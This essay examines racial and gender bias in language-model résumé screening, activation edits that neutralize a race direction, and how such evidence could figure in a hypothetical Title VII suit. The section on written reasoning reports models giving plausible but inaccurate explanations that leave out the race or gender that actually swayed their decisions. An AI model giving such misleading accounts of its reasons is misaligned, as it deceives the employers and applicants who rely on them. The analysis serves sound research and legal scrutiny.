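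Karvonen and Marks took 120 real résumés of IT workers, dropped nine very long ones, and gave each résumé names and pronouns suggesting a Black or White man or woman. They tested three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that users can only reach online (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash), with an older Claude for some trials, and four open ones (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and Gemma-3 in two sizes). Each model had to decide whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias:

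- a reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal
- a warning, borrowed from Tamkin and colleagues, not to discriminate either for or against disadvantaged groups
- advice to look for hidden assumptions and for requirements that exclude protected groups unnecessarily
- a long statement on fairness, which warns that a screening system may favor one group "even with good intentions"

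With a bare prompt, the instructions seemed to work, as earlier studies had found. Then Karvonen and Marks added Meta's name, some office locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With the legal reminder, Mistral's model now accepted 98 of 222 applications with Black names and 66 of the same 222 with White names. Averaged over the four instructions, its gap was almost 12 percentage points. The table shows how many points higher the interview rate was for Black names:

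| Model | Legal reminder | Neither for nor against | Hidden assumptions | Long statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |

No instruction was best for every model. Women also did better than men, usually by a smaller margin. Asking the online models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering removed most of the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt added that only the top 10% of candidates should get through. Under those conditions, with the long fairness statement, Gemini interviewed 50% of the women and 36% of the men.

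Meta's careers page praises diversity, so the models may have been following a hiring preference the page implied. When Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages about diversity, the gaps stayed about the same size. Gaps in the same direction also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir, though both texts contain a line or two about inclusion or varied backgrounds. Unlike a real employer's prompts, theirs contained almost no information about the job itself.

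### Audits of newer models

An audit of this kind needs only inputs and outputs, and several research groups have since run larger ones. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026 on about 6,000 real job postings. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates who differed only in their names. GPT-3.5, the one model from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of:

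(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

This is slightly more than the 1.6 points by which large American employers favored White names in a field experiment. None of the later models significantly favored White names. Nine favored Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 was also the only model to favor men. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues think developers' efforts to train bias out of their models first overshot and then improved. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not test it. Their prompts named the employer and the job but did not describe the company's culture, so GPT-5.4-mini might show a gap if the prompts included the details that Karvonen and Marks added.

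In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) reused Karvonen and Marks's résumés. They had one language model suggest features that might sway a decision, then added or removed each feature and counted how often the decision changed. Five of the seven models tested favored women and five favored Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 points. All the models had to reason in writing before deciding, which may explain why these gaps are smaller than the ones Karvonen and Marks found.

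The direction of the bias varies more than these results suggest. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) had six small models rate how well a job suited a candidate, and varied the job ad. Women scored lower when the ad had a title such as "Regional Director" and words such as "competitive". Non-White candidates scored lower when the ad included the phrase "seamless cultural fit". The candidate profiles stated race and sex, whereas a résumé usually contains only clues to them.

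The direction of gender bias can also vary by occupation. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes an experiment with 98 occupations in which the average gap between men and women was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones. Bias can also vary between decisions by the same model. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that several older models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé but suggested paying her less.

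Some of the disagreement comes from the audits themselves. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only names, and found none significant after correcting for the number of tests. In their work, asking a model to rank applicants rather than rate them mattered about as much as the applicants' demographics. Castleman and colleagues wrote pairs of equally qualified résumés and let the models decline to choose. The models often chose anyway, and in some occupations, such as software engineering, a few models favored Black and female candidates.

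These experiments hold qualifications fixed, so they cannot predict what happens to real applicants, who differ in much more than their names. Software could add a few points for a Black name and still reject Black applicants more often because of other things it rewards. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4 million applications that one vendor's algorithms had assessed for 156 employers. About 26% of applications from Black applicants went to positions where the algorithms' results showed adverse impact against Black applicants under Title VII standards. Earlier studies that pooled all the positions had not shown this disparity.

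### Finding a direction and neutralizing it

A network turns each word, or part of a word, into a list of thousands of numbers, its activations, and recalculates the list at each of several dozen layers. Karvonen and Marks looked for race in these lists. At each layer, the procedure is:

1. Run the network on short invented scenarios about people whom the text marks as Black or White, and average the activations for each group.
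2. Subtract one average from the other. Divide each number in the result by how much it usually varies, so that a few large numbers don't dominate, and scale the whole list to length 1. This is the concept direction, u.
3. Calculate how far along u each group's average lies, and take the midpoint, b.
4. When the network reads a résumé, slide every activation v along u until it reaches the midpoint:

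v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Here v·u is how far v extends along the direction u. The researchers found a second direction, for gender, in the same way and neutralized both.

In an invented network with only two numbers per word, suppose the averages are (1, 1) for one group and (4, 5) for the other, and that both numbers vary equally. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so u is (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie 1.4 and 6.4 along it, and the midpoint is 3.9. An activation of (5, 5) lies 7 along it, which is 3.1 too far, so the edit changes it to:

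(5, 5) − 3.1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.14, 2.52)

After the edit, every activation lies at 3.9 along u. The network can no longer use differences in that direction, whatever caused them.

The directions came from simple scenarios, some unrelated to hiring, yet they worked on real résumés. Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining gaps were typically under 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. They note that an earlier attempt to erase race from two smaller models removed only about half the bias and generalized poorly to other prompts.

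These figures are averages over the four instructions, so gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. After the edit, the smaller Gemma-3 model favored women by 5.4 points with the hidden-assumptions instruction, up from 3.6 before the edit, but favored men by 3.2 points with the long statement.

The edit also had side effects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Mistral's model lost 0.1 points and the smaller Gemma-3 lost 3.7. The effect on interview rates in the Meta test was larger. Averaged over the four instructions, they changed as follows:

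| Model | White names, before and after | Black names, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 34% → 33% | 46% → 33% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48% → 67% | 59% → 67% |

The gap in Mistral's model closed because Black candidates received fewer interviews. With Gemma, all candidates received more interviews, and the gap closed because White candidates gained the most. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. That explanation fits Mistral's model, but removing a preference for Black candidates should not lead Gemma to select more of them. The edit must also have changed something else, such as how readily Gemma selects candidates in general.

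### Race inferred from a college

Karvonen and Marks also tested whether language models infer a candidate's race from a college, as Derek Mobley alleged hiring software can. They removed names from the résumés and added one line saying the candidate was an active member of a college's alumni tech network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). They chose Howard and Georgetown because both are in Washington, and Morehouse and Emory because both are in Atlanta.

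All four open models favored the historically Black colleges. The average gap was 7.6 points for Mistral's model and the smaller Gemma-3, and between 2 and 3 points for the other two. So removing names, a common way of making applications anonymous, did not make the decisions neutral.

However, the colleges differ in more than race. Morehouse is a men's college while Emory admits both sexes, and the colleges may also differ in prestige or in the subjects they are known for. A model that favored Howard over Georgetown because of Howard's engineering program would produce the same gap. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations. Their best evidence against them is that the edit, which they built from scenarios unrelated to these colleges, shrank Mistral's gap from 7.6 points to about 1. If the model had only been responding to engineering programs, neutralizing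 a direction derived from scenarios about Black and White people should have made little difference.

The result for the smaller Gemma-3 is harder to interpret. Its gap went from 7.6 points in favor of the historically Black colleges to about 2 points in favor of the others. The edit may have uncovered a preference for Georgetown and Emory that the racial preference had hidden, or it may have disturbed something unrelated.

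### Written reasoning that leaves race out

An employer might not catch such a bias by reading the model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks searched the online models' written reasoning in the tests where those models showed significant gaps, first by keyword and then with GPT-4o, and found no mention of race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which its developers had trained to reason at length before answering. On 63 résumés, its decision changed when the candidate's name and pronouns changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

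In one example, Claude screened the same résumé, which described about twenty years of military IT work, under two names. For "Tamika Williams", Claude called the skills transferable in its reasoning and concluded that she was worth interviewing "despite some format issues". For "Todd Baker", it counted the "outdated resume format" and the lack of experience at modern tech companies against him, and rejected him. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

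Arcuschin and colleagues found the same on a larger scale, using a looser standard. They call a bias "unverbalized" if the model cites the feature as a reason in at most 30% of the decisions the feature reversed. Across hiring, loans and university admissions, all 22 unverbalized gender biases favored women, and all 21 racial or ethnic ones favored minorities. To check their method, they instructed a model to apply 40 secret biases, and the method detected 34 of them.

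xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was the exception. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and said that a candidate named Shanice was probably from an underrepresented minority. But in loan decisions it also called such facts "irrelevant to financial underwriting". So neither mentioning race in the reasoning nor omitting it proves whether race affected the decision.

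### Encoding, dependence and reason

"The model discriminates by race" can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence: that the network encodes race, that its output depends on that encoding, or that race is the model's reason for the output.

A network encodes a trait such as race or gender if someone can recover that trait from its activations. Such encoding is very common. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) used a language model to turn 1,112 applications to a master's program into lists of numbers. When a simple formula was applied to the lists for a random man and a random woman, it correctly identified the woman 99.6% of the time. After the researchers replaced names, pronouns and other obvious clues, it was still correct 81.3% of the time.

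On its own, finding a concept direction is weak evidence that a model encodes the concept, because splitting résumés at random and subtracting the model's average activations for one half from those for the other also produces a direction. The direction that Karvonen and Marks found is meaningful because it carried over from invented scenarios to real résumés and then to colleges.

As with proxy capacity and proxy use, a network can encode race without depending on it, and may still encode race after its outputs have become neutral. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers pushed the activations of an older model, Llama 2, from one gender toward the other. The model then favored words for the new gender 92.6% of the time, but a fresh test could still recover the original gender from the activations with 99.3% accuracy, up from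 78.1% before the push. Karvonen and Marks say they aimed to stop race and gender from influencing decisions, not to remove every trace of them.

The evidence for dependence is much better. If only the name changes and the decision changes with it, the decision depends on the name. Showing that it depends on race requires testing many names. GPT-3.5 accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The name changed the decision in all of these pairs, but some of the reversals must reflect quirks of particular names, so only the imbalance between the two numbers points to race. For the same reason, a rejected candidate can learn little from one flipped decision about why she was rejected.

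The edit also shows that the decision depends on something inside the network that distinguishes Black people from White people across several kinds of clue. Arcuschin and colleagues cite this result because they treated their models as black boxes and so could not identify how a name led to a decision. But the direction may capture more than race. The names and scenarios used to find it may also have differed in social class or age, and the edit would neutralize those differences too. An investigator could check by moving the activations equally far along an unrelated direction. If that also closed the gap, the effect would not be specific to the race direction. She could also move a White candidate's activations to the Black average, leaving the résumé unchanged, and see whether his interview rate rose to match that of Black candidates.

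Even a perfect version of this experiment would not show why a model's scores differ by race or gender. Isley and colleagues trained a model to predict the scores that admissions officers had given, then compared its scores for male and female versions of the same application. The model scored the male versions 0.64 points lower on a scale from 4 to 20, with a wide margin of error. Yet the officers showed no significant preference once the researchers accounted for hundreds of relevant facts, such as grades and work experience. The lists of numbers that represented each application in the model had captured some of those facts poorly, so the model used gender as a substitute for the missing information. When the researchers replaced the lists with 396 specific measures chosen with the admissions staff, the gap almost disappeared.

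They suggest the same may have happened at Amazon. Its models might have penalized the word "women's" because they lacked job-relevant information that correlated with gender, not because past decisions were prejudiced.

A language model that favors Black candidates could likewise be responding to race itself, to hardship that it associates with race, or to a prediction about what companies like Meta want. Neutralizing the race direction would close the gap in all three cases, because the model uses race at some point in each. To tell them apart, an investigator would have to vary the other facts, for instance by stating each candidate's family income or telling the model that the company wants no attention paid to diversity. Karvonen and Marks did part of this when they deleted Meta's diversity passages. That makes the third explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since the prompt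 still included the company's name.

Karvonen and Marks also looked for race-related features inside the networks while the models were writing their reasoning, and found them more easily in the later layers than by working backward from the final answer. This might mean the networks use race internally but leave it out of the text. The researchers consider this work exploratory because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis.

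Under *Manhart*, evidence that a network's output depends on race or sex might be enough to establish discrimination, even without an explanation of why it does. Such evidence would help a White or male candidate just as much. It would not satisfy *Feeney*, because a network's activations cannot show whether the employer knew about the gap between groups or wanted it.

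## A hypothetical lawsuit built on evidence from inside a model

Suppose a Black man applies to a private company for a job as a logistics analyst. The company runs an open language model on its own servers. In its prompt, the company describes the job and asks for a score from 0 to 100. It interviews everyone who scores at least 60. The applicant scores 56 and gets a rejection email. His résumé doesn't state his race, but it gives his name and a degree from Howard University, which is historically Black. He sues under Title VII for both disparate treatment and disparate impact, and a judge lets his expert examine the model.

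The case is hypothetical, and so are all its numbers. The expert finds the network's race direction with the averaging method that Karvonen and Marks used, then reruns the application in several versions:

| Version of the application | Score |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 56 |
| With a name more common among White men | 58 |
| With that name and a degree from Georgetown | 61 |
| Same text, race direction neutralized | 62 |
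| Same text, race direction set to White applicants' average | 66 |
| Same text, an unrelated direction neutralized | 56 |

### Whether he would have got the interview but for his race

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Title VII protects gay and transgender workers. It read "because of" as a but-for test, which means changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. An event can have many but-for causes, so the hypothetical applicant doesn't have to show that race was the only reason for his rejection, or even the main one.

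He has to say what the "one thing" is. Changing only his name leaves his score at 58, so he still misses the interview. But his college is also a clue to his race. Changing both raises his score to 61, though the company could reply that the model was responding to Georgetown's analytics program.

The internal edit leaves the résumé unchanged and shows what would have happened if the network could not have used the distinction it draws between Black and White people along that direction. This doesn't quite answer the but-for question either, because the law compares him with a White man, not with a man of unknown race. Setting the direction to the White average comes closer. Here he gets an interview under both edits, but if they had produced scores of 59 and 63, and only the higher score had earned an interview, the lawyers would have had to argue about which comparison the statute requires.

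The edit could also have changed his score for reasons unrelated to race, as it seems to have done with one of the Gemma models, so the expert should run it on White applicants too. If the model simply marks Black applicants down, White applicants should lose a few points, since the edit also moves them toward the midpoint. If they gain four points instead, much of his six-point gain may be unrelated to race. Xiang and Raji warn that judges often don't know what would indicate causality in an algorithm, so the expert would have to explain what each test shows.

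Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same application can get different scores. Suppose the original reaches 60 in 30% of runs and the edited version in 70%. If the edit never turns a success into a failure, the chance that the applicant would have got the interview with the edit, given that he was rejected without it, is:

(0.7 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) = 57%

He only has to prove causation to a "more likely than not" standard, so this would be just enough. If the edited version succeeded in 60% of runs, twice as often as the original, the figure would be 43%, which would not be enough.

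Title VII also offers an easier standard. Since 1991, a worker can establish a violation by showing that race was a "motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the decision. The two points that the applicant loses for his name might satisfy that, although the word "motivating" suggests that somebody had a motive. If the company proves that it would have rejected him anyway, he gets no damages and no job, only a declaration, some kinds of injunction and his lawyers' fees. The easier standard doesn't cover age claims, or race claims under Section 1981, an 1866 statute on contracts. Both require but-for causation.

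### Whether dependence on race is enough

The applicant would start with *Manhart*, in which the pension fund's formula was enough to show discrimination. *Bostock* contains an example closer to software. The Court imagined an employer that has applicants check a single box on a form if they are either Black or Catholic, and rejects everyone who checks it. That employer would violate Title VII even if it took care never to learn any particular applicant's race or religion.

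To answer the defense that nobody at the company knew he was Black, the applicant could argue that the race direction works like that box, except that the software checks it for him. But the employer in the example chose to ask the question and to reject people for their answers, while the hypothetical company did not know that its model contained such a direction.

In *EEOC v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2015), the Supreme Court considered the case of a clothing chain that rejected a Muslim applicant because of her headscarf, without being told that she wore it for religious reasons. The Court held that the ban on intentional discrimination "prohibits certain motives, regardless of the state of the actor's knowledge". Under this wording, the applicant in the hypothetical lawsuit can win without proving that the company knew his race, but he must still prove a motive.

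He might point out that Title VII's main ban doesn't contain the word "intentionally". But the provision on compensatory and punitive damages does, so a court could conclude that dependence on race violates the ban and still refuse him those damages because nobody discriminated on purpose.

The case law on stereotypes helps him more. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), an accounting firm had put off making Ann Hopkins a partner. Partners had called her "macho" and suggested "a course at charm school", and one advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely. Four justices wrote that an employer acts on the basis of gender if it acts on a belief that a woman cannot or must not be aggressive. They also wrote that stereotyped remarks do not necessarily prove that gender played a part in a decision, and that the worker must show that the employer actually relied on it. This distinction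 resembles the one between a network that encodes race and a network whose output depends on it. The applicant's expert has evidence of reliance, which is often the harder part to prove when people made the decision.

The same four justices wrote that an applicant's sex was a motivating reason if a truthful employer, asked for its reasons at the moment of the decision, would have said that one of them was that she was a woman. In the hypothetical case, a truthful recruiter would say only that the applicant scored below 60.

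Some courts don't require the decision-maker to be aware of the bias. In *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999), a Black customer service representative lost her job in a layoff based on performance ratings. The federal appeals court for the First Circuit held that the question was whether the employer had treated her differently because of race, either consciously or through unthinking stereotypes. The Supreme Court has been less clear. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), it extended disparate impact to subjective promotion decisions, partly because a search for discriminatory intent might leave "subconscious stereotypes and prejudices" untouched. That reasoning suggests such prejudices may fall outside disparate treatment.

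If unconscious bias counts as intent, then intent means little more than that race affected how the decision-maker judged someone. That reasoning extends easily to a model, since the company gave the model the same task that Kodak gave its supervisor. But Kodak's supervisor was a person whose state of mind the law could attribute to the company. No court has to treat a network's activations as a state of mind, and *Feeney*'s definition of purpose gives judges a good reason not to. The cat's paw rule doesn't help the plaintiff either unless a prejudiced person in the process meant to cause rejections like this one.

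The applicant's best chance of proving intent is still to find evidence of what people intended. If an earlier audit showed that the model marked Black applicants down, and a manager wrote that this was a reason to keep it, the expert's edit would connect the manager's choice to this rejection.

### Whether the model's explanation can be a pretext

Most workers have no such message from a manager, so they usually rely on the framework from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). McDonnell Douglas had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic, and refused to rehire him after he took part in a protest that blocked roads to its plant. The Supreme Court set out three steps for deciding whether an employer's stated reason hides discrimination. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), courts have also applied these steps to claims under statutes on age, disability, housing and contracts.

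The hypothetical applicant can complete the first step without an expert by showing that he is Black, that he was qualified, and that the company rejected him and kept looking for people with similar qualifications.

The company must then give a lawful reason. It doesn't have to prove the reason, but the Supreme Court said in 1981 that the reason must be clear and reasonably specific. "He scored 56" may be too vague, because the applicant wouldn't know what to rebut. Suppose the company adds that he lacked recent experience with inventory software, which is the explanation the model wrote beside the score.

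At the third step, he has to show that the reason is a pretext. His expert adds two years of inventory software to the résumé, and the score rises only from 56 to 56.5. She also finds White applicants who lacked the same experience but still got interviews. The reason is therefore a poor account of how the model reached its score, much like Claude's comments about résumé format in the experiment by Karvonen and Marks.

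The false explanation would hurt the company more if a manager had invented it. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the Supreme Court let juries infer discrimination from a false explanation, because someone who lies about a decision may be covering up an unlawful purpose. In the hypothetical case, the company repeated what the software had written, so nobody lied. Several appeals courts protect an employer that honestly believed its stated reason, even if the reason was wrong. The company's other reason, that he scored below 60, is true.

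The case would be different if a recruiter had asked the model for five explanations and chosen the one that sounded safest, because a person would then have picked a cover story. Shifting explanations can also be evidence of pretext, but a language model may write a different explanation each time someone asks, so a company that quotes its model twice could look evasive even if nobody there is hiding anything.

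In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues argue that AI systems should, for now, meet a standard of explanation similar to the one for people. They think an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the output, and should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why similar cases came out differently. The model's sentence about inventory software is a wrong answer to the first question. The expert's experiments address the other two. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also note that people, too, are notoriously inaccurate when they explain their decisions afterward.

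The Seventh and Eleventh Circuits let workers avoid the three steps by using other ways of assessing a claim, such as considering all the evidence of intent together, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workers Chip Away at Decades-Old Workplace Bias Test in Courts*. In those courts, the applicant could present the edit alongside the company's emails and hiring figures without proving that anyone gave a false reason.

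### The 2026 petitions against *McDonnell Douglas*

Justice Thomas has written that he would like to reconsider whether the *McDonnell Douglas* framework "remains a workable and useful evidentiary tool", according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Potential Castaway* (2026). The Supreme Court has so far declined requests to do so. On January 12, 2026, it refused to hear *Licinio v. New York*, in which the Pacific Legal Foundation argued that judges had made up the framework and that it kept workers from using the protections Congress wrote. In May, it refused a case about the framework's "continued viability", according to Mealey's *High Court Rejects Cases On Union Authority, McDonnell Douglas, DEI Bias, More* (2026). In October, it declined to revisit the framework in the case of a Black career counselor fired by a government contractor, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black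 Counselor's Bias Suit*.

The Court was due to consider two other petitions, *Shelton v. Cuyahoga Metropolitan Housing Authority* and *Laughlin v. Miami-Dade County*, on September 28. Shelton asked the Court to overrule *McDonnell Douglas* or, failing that, to decide whether a worker must disprove the employer's reason at the third step, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Potential Castaway Part 2*. The Court had already declined to take up a similar question in *Huber v. Westar Foods*, according to JD Supra's *The erosion of McDonnell Douglas*.

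That second question matters a good deal to the hypothetical applicant because he can't disprove that he scored below 60. If he only had to show that race also played a part, the expert's edit would address that point, though he would still need to connect it with somebody's intent. As of December 2026, lower courts still use the framework and still disagree about whether a worker must satisfy it.

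### When the model favors Black applicants

The models that Karvonen and Marks tested mostly favored Black candidates, so the next plaintiff could easily be White. Suppose another company's model gives a White applicant a score of 58, and neutralizing the model's race direction raises the score to 61.

Until 2025, some courts would have required additional evidence from him. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, alleged that the Ohio Department of Youth Services had denied her a promotion and later demoted her because of her sexual orientation. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the Sixth Circuit rejected her claim because she had not met its requirement that majority-group workers show "background circumstances" suggesting that the employer discriminates against the majority. Workers typically did so with evidence that someone from the relevant minority had made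 the decision, or with statistics. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the extra requirement because Title VII protects every individual equally.

The old rule would have fit software oddly, since software belongs to no group but can produce any number of statistics. Now the hypothetical White applicant can make his initial case in the same way as the Black one. He still has to prove intent, and evidence that the score depends on race falls short of that for him too. *Ames* also doesn't guarantee that the Supreme Court will hear such workers' cases. In November 2026, the Court refused to review the case of a White former news anchor who said the Fifth Circuit had held her to an improperly high standard, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Revisit Toss Of White Anchor's Race Bias Suit*.

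If the company's prompt included a statement praising diversity, the plaintiff could argue that it was an instruction to prefer Black candidates. To test this, his expert could delete the statement and run the model again. If the gap stayed about the same, as it did when Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's diversity passages, the statement probably didn't cause it.

Xiang and Raji point out that the law on race and sex has long applied symmetrically, and that many landmark cases had white male plaintiffs. They advise researchers to consider whether they would want the majority to use their definitions of fairness against a minority.

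### Getting the model, and the expert, into court

Federal procedure lets a party inspect and test an opponent's electronic data if the data are relevant and the request is proportionate to the needs of the case. Trade secrets are not automatically exempt, but a judge can limit who sees them, for example by requiring the expert to work on an isolated computer at the company's office.

The hypothetical company is a convenient defendant because it holds the numbers that make up its model. If it had sent its résumés to an online model from OpenAI or Anthropic, a company outside the lawsuit would hold those numbers. The applicant would need a subpoena and a good answer to the objection that he could simply submit altered résumés instead. He might have to rely on the first three rows of the table.

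The expert also needs the exact version of the model, its settings, the prompt and the application as the model received it. Small changes in the prompt altered the gaps that Karvonen and Marks measured, so the company could easily challenge a rough reconstruction. A company must preserve relevant data once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, but it may have replaced the model before the applicant learned that software had scored him.

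Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence then requires his lawyers to show it is more likely than not that the expert's opinion rests on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that she applied those methods reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges might consider whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, what standards govern its use, and whether the field generally accepts it.

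Swapping names on résumés should survive this scrutiny, since researchers have used the method on human employers for decades. The internal edit is easier to challenge because Karvonen and Marks measured average gaps over many résumés, which gives no error rate for one man's score. Another expert could also choose different scenarios or layers and find a somewhat different direction. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when the gap between it and the data is too great. The company would argue that the gap is too great when an expert uses a method validated on averages to draw a conclusion about one rejection.

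The expert could narrow that gap by measuring how often the method is wrong. She might make 100 copies of a model with no measurable racial disparity, train 50 of them to mark Black applicants down, and have a colleague test all 100 without knowing which were trained that way. If the edit flagged 45 of the biased copies and three of the other 50, she could tell the judge that it misses about 10% of biased models and wrongly flags about 6% of neutral ones. She would still need to repeat the test for individual scores.

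In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), the Third Circuit upheld the exclusion of a psychologist's testimony about implicit bias, which drew on research about the general population and not on the company's own managers. The expert in the hypothetical lawsuit, by contrast, has examined the software that scored the applicant.

Proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability standards of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, if those standards would apply to the same opinion from a witness. It would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments. The federal courts' rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. Under the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

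The rule would have little effect on the applicant's use of the edit as evidence, because an expert presents it. The rule might matter if the company offered an automated fairness report, or the model's written explanation, as proof of why he was rejected. If the company offered the explanation only to show what its recruiter had read and believed, it could argue that the rule doesn't apply.

### When the company's expert finds nothing

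Suppose the company's expert neutralizes what he calls the race direction, and the applicant's score stays at 56. The company would present this as proof that race played no part.

An edit that leaves the score unchanged is much weaker evidence than one that changes it. If the score changes, it must depend on something the edit changed. If it stays the same, the expert may have found a poor direction, edited too few layers, or missed a form of dependence that a single direction can't capture. The network might also have recovered the applicant's race from other activations. Karvonen and Marks chose their method to reduce bias, but a defendant has an incentive to choose one that finds nothing.

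Averages can also hide a dependence. A penalty that applies only to Black women will look small in a test on all Black applicants or all women. Xiang and Raji note that Black women have often struggled to win discrimination cases if they could not show that their experience reflected discrimination against Black people or women in general. An audit that tests only those broader groups would repeat that mistake.

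Small samples create similar problems for name-swapping tests. Suppose a company tests 200 pairs of résumés, and the decision differs within 5% of the pairs, half in each direction. The measured gap is zero, but the margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(0.05 / 200) = 3.1 percentage points

The result is therefore consistent with a real gap of up to three points in either direction. The company would need about 7,700 pairs to reduce the margin to half a point.

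A null result is more convincing if the expert has shown that his method would have found a problem. He could plant a known racial penalty in a copy of the model and check that the same edit removes it. If it does, but the edit doesn't change the original model's scores, and a large name-swapping test also finds little effect, the company has good evidence that race made little difference.

The company could also accept the applicant's result but dispute its meaning. Its expert might find that the direction also separates rich from poor applicants, and that White applicants with signs of poverty lose just as many points. If social class explained the whole penalty, the score would not depend on race as such, and the applicant would have to rely on disparate impact.

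### What the edit adds to an impact claim

For that claim, the applicant's lawyers need results for everyone who applied. Suppose the company's model interviews 200 of 1,000 White applicants and 30 of 250 Black applicants. The expert reruns all the applications with the race direction neutralized and sets the cut-off so that the total number of interviews stays at 230:

| | White applicants | Black applicants | Ratio |
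|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 200 (20%) | 30 (12%) | 0.60 |
| Edited model | 190 (19%) | 40 (16%) | 0.84 |

This evidence links the disparity to a particular part of the screening process, which answers the objection that the two groups merely had different qualifications. It also offers a possible less discriminatory alternative, since the edited model runs on the same servers and raises the ratio above the four-fifths yardstick.

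The applicant would still have to show that the edited model picks analysts who are just as good. He can't use the original model's scores to show this, because he is challenging those scores. He would need evidence of job performance, which the company has only for people it hired. The Office of Legal Counsel would resolve any reasonable doubt on this point in the employer's favor.

The company could also object that the edit is race-conscious, since its designers built it from descriptions of Black and White people. The objection has some force after *Ricci* and *Students for Fair Admissions*. But the edit applies the same operation to every applicant and, like Sharma's adjustments to credit data, does not target a particular selection rate. If a judge still accepted the objection, the applicant could propose a different model, or one that never receives names and colleges.

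Once the expert has run these tests, the company knows about them. Refusing an equally good alternative would then be evidence of intent, though the knowledge alone doesn't prove it. If the applicant proves intent, what managers knew also affects punitive damages. In *Kolstad v. American Dental Association* (1999), the Supreme Court allowed those damages against employers that discriminate despite perceiving a risk that they are breaking federal law.

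*Kolstad* also gives companies a reason to test, because it protects employers from some punitive damages if they made good-faith efforts to comply with Title VII. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have treated anti-bias testing, or its absence, as relevant evidence in discrimination cases, along with what the employer did about the results. A company that tests and ignores the results may be worse off than one that never tested, but a company that acts on them can use its response as evidence in its defense.

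When the company learned of the problem also matters. Suppose it rejected the applicant in March and received the expert's report in June. He can't use the report to show what anyone knew in March. If the same model rejects a woman in July, she can use the report to show that the company had been told of the problem by then. Her claim of intent is stronger than his if the company had also refused the edited version between June and July without a good reason.
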